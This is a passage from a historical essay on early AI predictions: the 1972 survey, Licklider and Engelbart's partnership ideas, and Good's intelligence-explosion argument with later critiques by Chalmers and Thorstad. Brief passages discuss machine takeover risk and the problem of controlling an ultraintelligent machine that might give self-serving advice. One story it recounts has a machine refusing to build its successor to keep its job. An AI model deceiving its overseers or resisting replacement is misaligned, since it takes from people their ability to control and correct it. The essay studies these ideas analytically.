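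Pierce called these "nice bets" but asked how long everyone would have to wait, and whether he would live to see the outcome. He thought it "good clean fun" to talk about future things that nobody can prove will not happen. This was a fair complaint about the bets, which had no deadline, and about phrases such as "a visible future", but it would not have applied to Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions, which were clear enough that they could be proved wrong.

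Claude Shannon, also on the panel, took a position between the two sides. He described a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had arranged computer scientists by how far they believed computers could think. Moore had put those who saw computers as glorified slide rules on the far right, and those who thought computers were already doing something close to thinking on the far left. He had put Shannon "a little left of center", and Shannon put Pierce close to the middle.

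Shannon's doubts are especially significant because he had signed the Dartmouth proposal, which conjectured that intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In 1961 he still held that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it exactly. But he added that one machine usually runs much more slowly when it imitates another, and that someone must first describe the thing to be imitated "exactly, and in all detail". "Of course, this we cannot do for the human brain," he said. His view was consistent with the 1955 conjecture, but he now emphasized how far anyone was from having such a description.

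Shannon also did not expect improved versions of the existing computers to be enough. A single wrong connection usually makes a computer malfunction, and most computers then did one small operation at a time. The brain, by contrast, keeps working when many of its parts fail, has a large fraction of its neurons active at once, and has local wiring that looks rather random. He suggested that machines for recognizing patterns or translating languages might need a design in which no single component has an easily described job, and he warned that such a machine might be very hard to invent.

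Two years later, in 1963, he gave rough dates. He expected "remarkable advances" from heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. Without a breakthrough in neurophysiology, he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets in that time, because they had at most a few thousand neurons and he credited the brain with ten billion. He also addressed what to do if machines become smarter than people and start to take over. Judging by the "I.Q. level of machines now in existence", he thought people would not face that problem for a long time, if ever. He described the question as "often discussed", which shows that the idea of machines exceeding people was already familiar in 1963 to those who talked about computers.

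### *Life* magazine and "Shaky"

The public got its most famous picture of such a machine in 1968, from Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In it HAL, a spaceship's computer, converses with the crew, plays chess with them and eventually turns on them. The film is still a landmark, and DiMarco (2023), who writes about computing at the University of Toronto, dates a 1973 book with 24 pages on AI by saying that it came half a decade after Kubrick's work.

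On 20 November 1970, two years after the film, *Life* published "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. Darrach added that other researchers found the timetable a little wishful and commonly said it would take fifteen years, but that "all agreed" there would be such a machine.

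Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser cites two histories of AI, in which McCorduck reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal and Daniel Crevier reports that he vehemently denied the statement as soon as he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, whom Darrach had also interviewed, told McCorduck that Darrach had described the robot hurrying from office to office, although the researchers were changing computers throughout his visit and never showed him anything. Raphael said that many of the direct quotations in the article were "imaginary or completely out of context".

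Other mistakes in the article can be confirmed without anyone's testimony. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, which was Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that with the right equipment the robot could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, collecting rocks and laying plank bridges over crevices. Crevier says the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

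These errors show that Darrach was careless with facts that anyone could check, and another person in the article complained of false quotations. This doesn't prove that he invented Minsky's words, but it makes him a poor authority for a figure as exact as three to eight years. The figure also conflicts with what Minsky had published three years earlier, when he allowed a generation.

Minsky's later account is not very reliable either. In the same interview he said that at the time he had believed in "realism", as expressed in McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no record of Minsky endorsing this view before 1981, and it fits poorly with Minsky's 1967 statement that he was "convinced" the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. The text of the rebuttal might help, but nobody seems to have quoted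 it at length in 1976 or later, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was asking whether anyone had a copy.

The best evidence of what Minsky expected in 1970 is therefore what he wrote in 1967, and historians should not use the quotation in *Life* as evidence of his views. The article still shows that by 1970 a popular magazine could describe to its readers a machine that would educate itself from average intelligence to genius and beyond. That idea, whoever supplied it, is very close to the one Good had published five years earlier.

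### The survey of 1972

Two years after Darrach claimed that all the researchers agreed, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered a survey that included a question on how long it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at the adult human level. Michie (1973) reported the survey in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*. Muehlhauser takes the results from *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which presents them more clearly.

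| Time until adult human-level intelligence | Period, counting from 1972 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) The typical respondent expected to wait several decades, and the largest group chose the longest period offered. If fifteen years had been a common estimate in 1970, more than about a quarter of the respondents would probably have chosen twenty years or less. Still, a quarter is a substantial minority, so Simon and Minsky were not alone. The poll was small, and Muehlhauser notes that nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

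The question was about machines matching adult humans, so the answers do not show how many respondents expected machines to surpass them. A separate question, on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, gives a closer indication. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming", even though researchers in the field mostly expected human-level machines to be decades away. A takeover would not necessarily require superior intelligence, however. Michie also described a working party that met at Lake Como in June 1972 and worried that city dwellers would come to depend on automatic systems for traffic, banking and policing that nobody could fully understand or control. Wiener had feared much the same thing from machines whose only advantage was speed.

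Michie himself thought there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress. To explain part of the difficulty, he compared the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the moon and back with a robot sent to the tobacconist's and back. The Apollo computer could follow routines written in advance, because a few equations could describe its world. The robot would face a much harder task, since it might find the stairs blocked, the door locked or the weather wet. He thought people fail to notice this difficulty because a lifetime of practice has made everyone a grandmaster at getting about and handling things. He expected complete working models "at the most primitive level" before long, but treated the time needed to bring them up to near-human performance as a separate question. Firschein and colleagues wrote in the same year that machines were "still remote" from a level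 of intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought.

### How much hype there was

Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement about human-level AI was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate it by relying on a few famous predictions. His main examples are Simon's 1960 line and the *Life* quotation, which both look much weaker when read with the surrounding passage or the denials. He also found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't estimate how soon human-level machines would arrive. A collection of published forecasts that he sorted contains only five made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, in which case the surviving forecasts overstate the field's optimism.

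The ten-year predictions of 1957 and Minsky's statement of 1967, however, have survived scrutiny and mean much the same in context as out of it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the early claims against the field from 1965 on. In 2006 McCarthy said the Dartmouth meeting had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". According to Muehlhauser, most researchers had realized this by the mid-1970s and had become wary of giving dates.

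He also considered whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He thinks he might well have believed them after fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky, but that after more than 40 hours his views would probably have been closer to those of Shannon and Pierce. This is only a guess, and he already knew how the next fifty years had turned out.

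## Partnership instead of replacement: Licklider and Engelbart

In 1960, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people and computers should think together. That same year, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Licklider was asking what people should do with computers in the meantime, and did not dispute forecasts like Simon's.

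In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) took the name of his idea from biology. Only one kind of insect pollinates the fig tree, and its larvae feed inside the tree, so each species needs the other. Licklider thought no existing system joined people and computers in this way. Older machines merely extended a person's arm or eye. In some newer systems, people did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped".

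Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, traces Licklider's thinking partly to SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a computerized network for American air defence. Licklider became involved with the project in 1951, and in 1957 he drafted a manuscript called "The Truly SAGE System or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking".

### How Licklider spent his working time

In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider also tried to record what a scientist does all day. He could find no such study, so he observed himself. He soon noticed that his main activity was keeping records, so he settled for less detail than he had planned.

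Licklider spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures, after which he needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He also admitted that clerical convenience determined to an "embarrassingly great extent" which problems he attempted.

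This is a sample of one, and Licklider acknowledged that it was inadequate. If the figure is right, a machine that did all the preparation instantly would let a person do six to seven times as much work. Licklider also hoped that people would take on problems they had been avoiding, and that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable events, which are so numerous that one or another occurs fairly often. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, plot graphs and look things up. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with a "clearly secondary status". He wrote that people would supply the goals "of course, at least in the early years", which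 left open whether they always would.

### Five obstacles

Licklider illustrated how far away this was by imagining a commander who directs a battle with a computer of the time. The commander formulates his problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer calculates for 47 seconds and prints a twenty-foot sheet of numbers, but the battle is already over.

The first obstacle was that a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. Licklider's solution was time-sharing, in which a computer switches rapidly between many users. He expected that in ten or fifteen years "thinking centers" would combine time-sharing with the functions of a library, and he imagined a network linking them.

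Storage was another problem, since holding much of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars. Licklider proposed storing mainly numerical data and references and leaving the rest in books. The computer also had to find stored items without searching its whole memory. He recommended a scheme by his colleague Edward Fredkin that stores words in a tree, with a branch for each letter. To find "cat", the machine follows c, then a, then t, and "car" shares the first two steps. Finding "cat" takes three steps however many words the memory holds.

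Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle to a partnership between people and computers. People can give each other a goal, such as getting from Boston to Los Angeles, without a detailed route, but they had to tell a computer of 1960 each step to take. One remedy was to let users call up ready-made pieces of program by name. The other was to write programs that work out their own way to a goal, as researchers in artificial intelligence were trying to do. Licklider thought their results were so far only a "demonstration in principle", but the partnership would benefit if they succeeded.

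The last obstacle was that most computers communicated with their users through an electric typewriter. Licklider wanted a surface on which both the user and the computer could draw and write. For users such as generals, who could not easily leave their work to learn to type, he also wanted a machine that recognized about 2,000 spoken words.

### "10 or 500" years

Licklider called believers in machine intelligence "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", so he evidently counted himself among them. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of the functions then considered unique to it. To avoid an argument, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He already had some evidence of progress, such as an IBM program that proved geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students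 and made similar mistakes.

Licklider expected a fairly long interim first. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. He allowed five years to develop symbiosis, which left fifteen to use it. The fifteen "may be 10 or 500", he wrote, but those years should be "intellectually the most creative and exciting" in human history.

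Licklider's range of 10 to 500 years is almost useless as a forecast, but his proposal did not need an accurate one, only an interim long enough to justify five years of development. I. J. Good later took a similar view, remarking that symbiosis would serve until an ultraintelligent machine existed.

### What Engelbart wanted to improve

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had been pursuing a similar goal since 1951. He had been influenced by Vannevar Bush's 1945 article on machines for handling knowledge. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, Engelbart (1962) told Bush that for years he had met "almost nothing but negative reactions".

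Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined his aim as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems, including ones that had seemed insoluble. He imagined an architect designing a house on a screen three feet across with the help of a computer called the "clerk". The computer calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

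Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* argues that culture has already extended everyone's abilities in four ways: through tools, language, methods of working, and training in all three. He treated a trained person and these aids as a single system, so the computer was only part of what he wanted to improve. Giving an architect a computer would achieve little if he went on working as he had with paper.

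To show how much depends on tools, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He wrote more slowly and less precisely, and when he hurried, his letters grew larger. He suggested that a civilization with only brick-sized pencils would have kept fewer records and worked out fewer long arguments, even if its people had brains as powerful as ours. This is plausible but speculative, since the experiment showed only that a heavy pencil is harder to write with. He expected a machine that could copy and rearrange text to have the opposite effect. If redrafting were easy, a writer could let a first draft become more tangled, follow more complicated ideas, and then adopt working methods that had been too laborious.

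Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier" because he did not expect to make anyone more intelligent. He later accepted it, reasoning that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system rather than to the person. Ashby's machine was meant to search for solutions without consulting its designer, whereas Engelbart's system could not work without a person in it. Engelbart and Licklider both wanted to exceed what an unaided human mind can do. Unlike those who expected machines to surpass people, they kept a person in the system that would do this.

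### Using the tools to improve the tools

Engelbart recommended helping computer programmers first. One of his nine reasons was that it is easy to test whether a program works. The most important was that his own researchers would have to write programs, so anything that helped programmers would speed up the research. He called this the "basic regenerative feature" of his plan.

Engelbart proposed assigning four to six people to make themselves better at their own job. They might begin with a program that finds faults in other programs, use it to finish a second tool sooner, and use both to build a third. He advised them to build quick, rough versions, because even these would help with the next tool. If they had made no obvious gains after a year or so, they should adopt more scientific methods. Later, one group would keep "lifting itself by the bootstraps" while another adapted its products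 for outside use.

Engelbart thought the first group's research could probably "spiral upwards indefinitely". This sounds like Good's intelligence explosion, except that the designers are people, whose inborn abilities stay the same. In Good's argument the machine is the designer, so each improvement produces a better designer. If two weeks of a ten-week job go on decisions that no tool can shorten, better tools alone can never reduce the job to less than two weeks. Engelbart could have replied that better language and methods would also improve the decisions, which is why he wanted to redesign them together with the tools. Even so, progress would depend on how fast people can learn new ways of working.

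The two ideas are not entirely separate. Engelbart suggested that programs might eventually make "fairly sophisticated modifications" to other programs automatically. In a fictional dialogue in his report, a user explains that the computer is now "in the executive seat" and is asking him the questions. If the machine took over more and more of the steps, the system would come to resemble a machine that improves itself, though Engelbart did not propose this.

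He argued that work could start at once, before anyone had learned how to make computers more intelligent.

### ARPA pays for both

Licklider soon had public money to spend on these ideas. The Kennedy administration wanted better systems for commanding military forces, and in June 1961 the Defense Department gave the task to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). According to Kita, a study for the agency named automated command as the ultimate goal, but found that for now the staff "must still be the dominant information processing elements". It recommended research on communication between people and machines and on problem solving and learning, so it supported both partnership and automation from the start.

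*Licklider at the Information Processing Techniques Office, Begins Funding Research* dates Licklider's appointment as director of ARPA's new computing office to 1 October 1962 and gives his initial budget as $10 million a year, though some accounts give higher figures. By Kita's count, eight of the first nine organizations the office funded in 1963 did work related to time-sharing. She finds this odd, because the study had not mentioned time-sharing and the early systems could not support the graphic displays that close partnership required. She attributes this to Licklider's desire for his network of thinking centers.

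Artificial intelligence also benefited. In June 1963 MIT received $2.2 million for Project MAC, which, according to *This week in The History of AI*, included the AI group of Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy. The figure covers the whole project, so it does not show how much went to AI. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, a secondary account, says ARPA began supporting McCarthy's work at Stanford the same month.

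Engelbart had funding by early 1963. He had proposed a computer on the premises with an interactive workstation, but Licklider told him to connect a display to a time-shared machine in Santa Monica, several hundred miles away. Engelbart recalled that the first year was "very unproductive". The Air Force had also been helping to pay for his work since March 1961, and NASA later supported it too. *Human intellect augmentation techniques* (Engelbart, 1969) was a contract report for NASA.

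Time-sharing suited both camps because anyone writing experimental programs wanted quick access to a computer. Before either received this money, Licklider and McCarthy had worked together on a small time-sharing system that served two users at first and later five. DARPA's own history, *Information Processing Techniques Office*, lists time-sharing, computer graphics and artificial intelligence among the fields in which the office made fundamental advances. The partnership idea thus helped fund research that others hoped would make human partners unnecessary.

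### What each side holds against the other

Licklider and Engelbart rarely criticized artificial intelligence. Engelbart called it perhaps the most useful work to guide his early research, and cited Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon. His main objection to making machines intelligent first was that it would take time, and society's problems were urgent. Licklider's main objection was that many problems are hard to formulate in advance, so people need a machine's help before they have a question to give it.

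The main objection to partnership is that it will not last, as Licklider conceded. Once a machine makes better judgements than its human partner, waiting for that person's approval only slows it down. Speed could cause trouble even before then. Licklider warned against counting on having more than ten minutes to make a critical military decision, and Norbert Wiener had argued that people cannot control a machine that acts faster than they can follow.

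The partnership may also weaken the human partner. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, use "intellectual augmentation" for technology that improves people's decisions or mental performance beyond what is normal, whether or not it changes how their minds work. A calculator gives its user the right answer without making her better at multiplication. Someone who regularly left moral decisions to an artificial adviser might even lose the ability to make them.

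Erler and Müller think this matters less in some areas than in others. A man who would rather not learn about investing can reasonably let a financial adviser, human or artificial, manage his savings. But if he can only repeat a machine's reasons for his moral choices, he has failed to develop an important part of himself. Erler and Müller prefer advisers that question users and prompt them to reason, or that explain a recommendation so that users can reject it.

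Another reply uses the philosopher Andy Clark's argument that an external device can become part of a person's mind. If it can, the adviser's reasoning is also the user's. This resembles Engelbart's claim that intelligence belongs to the whole system, but Clark requires the user to accept the device's information more or less automatically. In Licklider's partnership the person judges what the machine produces, which a user who met Clark's condition would no longer do.

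Erler and Müller also warn that people who cannot afford such aids could fall behind, and that employers might pressure staff to wear devices that monitor their attention. The existing advisers they cite, such as Siri and Alexa, are much less capable than current systems. Erler and Müller mostly set aside machines that surpass people in nearly every field, but they expect machines with superhuman ability in single fields to make some human work obsolete. They think this will strengthen the case for connecting brains directly to computers, a much closer union than Licklider's shared drawing surface. The technical difficulties are large, though, and they expect more ordinary aids to remain in use for some time.

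## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

J. C. R. Licklider conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he wrote mainly about the years before that. I. J. Good, who was interested in what would happen afterward, argued that a machine more intelligent than people would design one more intelligent than itself, and that its successors would do the same until human intelligence was far behind.

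Good was a statistician. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, his father came to England from Poland in 1903 and eventually opened a jewelry shop in London. Good won mathematics prizes at Cambridge, and early in the Second World War Britain's chess champion, Hugh Alexander, recruited him to the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park. He became Alan Turing's chief statistician there, and the two men played chess and talked about intelligent machines. As a Bayesian, Good started from a personal estimate of how probable something was and revised it as evidence came in, and his writing on AI is full of odds, prices and margins of error.

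### The idea before 1965

Good had written about the subject before his best-known paper on it came out in 1965. In a 1962 chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he predicted an "explosive development in science" and cited two earlier texts in a footnote. One is a page of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for 1951, the year Turing said that machines would outstrip "our feeble powers". The footnote does not specify how much of the argument that page contains, but it defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition sets a high standard but does not require unlimited growth.

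The other text is a report Good wrote for IBM in June 1959 on the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognize simple patterns. The extracts that Muehlhauser and lukeprog print show that the report already contained most of the argument. Good argued that once someone had designed a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, it could start designing a better one. An "explosion" would clearly follow, and people would no longer need to work. He thought this could lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

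The 1962 chapter explains how the explosion might come about, though it does not use the word "ultraintelligent". Good thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, but one at the level of "the baby Newton and better" would cost only a small percentage more than the human-baby machine. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Medicine would advance enormously every month, and machines might take over the leading role in science from people.

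Good started with the lizard because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only the last million went into the human form. He was using evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty. But evolution was not directed toward producing intelligence, and a step that took only a million years could still be the hardest for an engineer.

Good considered that machines might reach a ceiling and be merely "fantastically useful" for finding information. In that case, he wrote, the main hope of an explosion would lie in specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. An editorial note after his text expressed more doubt, suggesting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to get anywhere with them. Its example was psychical research, in which many of the best scientists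 had made no decisive progress for decades.

### The argument of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* grew out of talks that Good gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." The argument for an explosion comes two pages later and takes him three sentences. With one unstated step added, it runs as follows:

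1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. That machine could design a better one still, and so on for many generations.
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
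6. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

A machine that designs better than people do should be able to improve on its own design, since people produced that design. This assumes that a better design exists, and that designing better means producing better results, not just working faster or more cheaply.

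Good's argument assumes, without stating it, that the improvements would continue for many generations. Otherwise the result would be one better machine, or a few, and no explosion. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but people have disputed this assumption ever since.

Barrat notes that people who quote the argument usually leave out the proviso about docility. The proviso is also odd because a machine that gives honest advice on how to control it is already largely under control, while a machine out of control might give whatever advice suited it. People would therefore need to make the machine trustworthy before they could rely on its advice about how to control it.

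Good said little to defend his opening sentence. He wrote that the machine would give the human race "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", and that machines might solve problems created by "microbes and men". Barrat thinks he had in mind the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. That is plausible for a draft finished six months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Good himself later connected the sentence with the Cold War. But his argument covers only what an ultraintelligent machine could do if built, which is no reason to think that people would die out without one.

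Good also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. A machine that worried about being replaced might well object to such extensive changes too.

### "At double the cost"

The argument assumes that people can build the first ultraintelligent machine without help from an earlier one. Good explains how they would get beyond human level only in a reply to the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden. In August 1962 Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine only as intelligent as a man, because people can make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that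 if people could build one, then "at double the cost, the machine could exhibit ultraintelligence".

Good gave no argument for the figure of two, but how soon an explosion would follow human-level machines depends on it. If he was right, anyone who could afford a human-level machine could nearly afford an ultraintelligent one, and the explosion would follow soon after. If the step is long and expensive, human-level machines might exist for decades without leading to ultraintelligent ones.

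It is not obvious what the extra money would buy. A second machine of the same kind would add another ordinary mind, and two ordinary people do not equal one Newton. Twice as many artificial neurons might do better, but Good cited an estimate that whales have about three times as many neurons as people. "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" he wrote. If they are not, more neurons are not enough to produce ultraintelligence. In a footnote to the 1962 chapter, he had considered that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organize and become "mentally unbalanced", as a business can grow too large. He preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer, such as that a bigger head would make them top-heavy.

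Later experience with computers gives the estimate little support. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly, so each doubling of computing power added about the same gain as the one before. Linear growth can represent a lot of progress on some scales. In chess, for example, a fixed rise in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by a fixed factor. But nothing in the survey suggests that a single doubling would take a machine from ordinary ability to far beyond Newton.

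The philosopher David Chalmers has a better answer to Bowden. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Reproduction, Bowden's usual method, is not extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Programs and learning procedures usually are extendible, since nearly every program written so far could be improved. This difference is a reason to expect more from a human-level machine than from another human, without guessing at costs. However, it counts against one of Good's own suggestions, simulating all the neurons of a person at ten dollars each. Making a copy of an ordinary brain more accurate would not make it more intelligent than the original, though Chalmers thinks that such copies, running on fast hardware, might help people find a better method.

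### A machine worth a megakeynes

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be very expensive, so he tried to work out what it would be worth. He started from an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and used this amount as a unit. An ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes" (£100 million) to build it.

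A gamble breaks even when the prize multiplied by the chance of winning equals the stake. With a prize of a million keyneses and a stake of a thousandth of one, the project would break even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Good stated what chance he thought would justify the money, but his figure is uncertain. A web transcript of the paper has "108", with a note to check the superscript. He presumably wrote a negative power of ten, since no probability can be greater than 1. If it was 10⁻⁸, the expected return would be ten times the stake.

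The calculation has a larger problem, which Good noticed but did not pursue. He wrote that the machine would be worth far more than Keynes "although the sign is uncertain", because it might make the human race redundant. Suppose that a successful machine has a 60 per cent chance of being worth a megakeynes and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm. Its expected value falls to 200,000 keyneses, and the break-even chance of success rises to five in a billion. If benefit and harm are equally likely, the expected value is zero and no chance of success would justify spending anything. If harm is more likely, a higher chance of success makes the project worse. The decision therefore depends on how likely the machine is to be beneficial, which Good did not estimate.

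### Good's dates

Good made four forecasts of when such machines would arrive, which Muehlhauser traced to their original sources.

| Year | What Good expected | Dates implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | The explosion in 1978, at a cost of $10^(8.7 ± 1) | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" within the century | By 2000 |
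| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | 1984 to 2004 |

The 1959 forecast applied only if the machine came within a hundred years, which Good considered more likely than not. His 1962 cost estimate works out at about $500 million, but the cost could be ten times more or less. He based the estimate on the roughly ten billion neurons in the human cortex, but said it might be too high because electronic parts would soon work about a million times as fast as neurons.

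Between 1959 and 1970 Good made his central estimate about fifteen years later, so he expected a longer wait for the machine in 1970 than he had in 1959. He was still more optimistic than most of the researchers who answered the 1972 survey, even though it asked only about machines at the adult human level. Unlike Herbert Simon, he gave margins of error, but they were too narrow. His argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on any of these dates.

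### Whether the improvements would continue

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument in three stages: people will create human-level AI, they or the AI will improve it beyond the most intelligent human, and this will soon lead to superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as a level at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He adds the condition that nothing prevents people or machines from using their abilities, and he allows centuries for the first stage and decades for each of the others.

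The final stage is essentially Good's argument. Chalmers identified the assumption it depends on, which he calls the proportionality thesis, that skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion to intelligence. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, then after 49 generations the latest will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. But if a gain of 10 per cent leads to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines will keep improving forever without becoming more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designer. Good's argument doesn't establish which of these would happen.

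Chalmers finds the thesis somewhat plausible because the fairly small difference between Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad finds this evidence much too weak. He argues that a single case from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, cannot show that large gains would continue. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but designed no computers. In 2012 Chalmers replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of them had focused on the thesis.

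Thorstad expects diminishing returns mainly because good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the fish nearest the surface are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Progress in computer chips required ever more researchers and money because research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad thinks the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would face it too.

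The example of chips can also support Good's argument. Chips kept improving at a steady rate despite the fall in research productivity because the industry increased its efforts fast enough to compensate. In an intelligence explosion, better machines would themselves supply the extra research effort. The outcome would depend on whether that effort grew faster than ideas became harder to find, which neither Good nor Thorstad quantified.

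Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, steps that cannot be sped up and so hold back the whole process. Human decisions would have been one in Douglas Engelbart's plan for better programming tools. He also warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue. In a famous 1960 model, the world's population became infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

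These objections are strongest against the large claims in Chalmers's version. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Good said that machines would leave people far behind, but he didn't say how far, and his 1962 definition of an explosion required only that progress be faster than in any earlier period in any science. Such an explosion could happen and then stop long before machines surpassed people in intelligence by as much as people surpass mice.

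Chalmers adds that an explosion would not need more intelligent machines at every step if machines also became faster. Ray Solomonoff made this argument about speed in 1985. If machines that design computers double their own speed after two years, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These periods total four years, after which speed would in theory be infinite. The laws of physics would stop the process well before that, but a moderately intelligent machine that thought a thousand times faster than people could still outdo them at a great deal of research.

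Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at everything, but a machine that surpassed them only at programming could still design a better programmer. How far other abilities would improve along with programming is an open question. Chalmers expects a machine's ability to do science to keep up better than its capacity to be happy.

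He thinks that if an intelligence explosion doesn't happen, the most likely reason is that people or machines choose not to cause one. Good considered this possibility only for machines, in his reply to the story about the machine that wanted to keep its job.

### Evidence from 2026

AI systems now do part of AI research, so economists have begun to measure how much each improvement contributes to the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence about the explosion and argue that diminishing returns and bottlenecks may prevent one. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems keep speeding up their own progress without more researchers or computers. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is far more than Good meant.

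Their test multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the result is greater than 1.

- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The next number converts efficiency into capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many benchmarks. Algorithms that are 1 per cent more efficient add about 0.065 points to the index, which gives a value of 6.5 in their formula.
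- The last number is how much one extra point on the index adds to the productivity of AI research.

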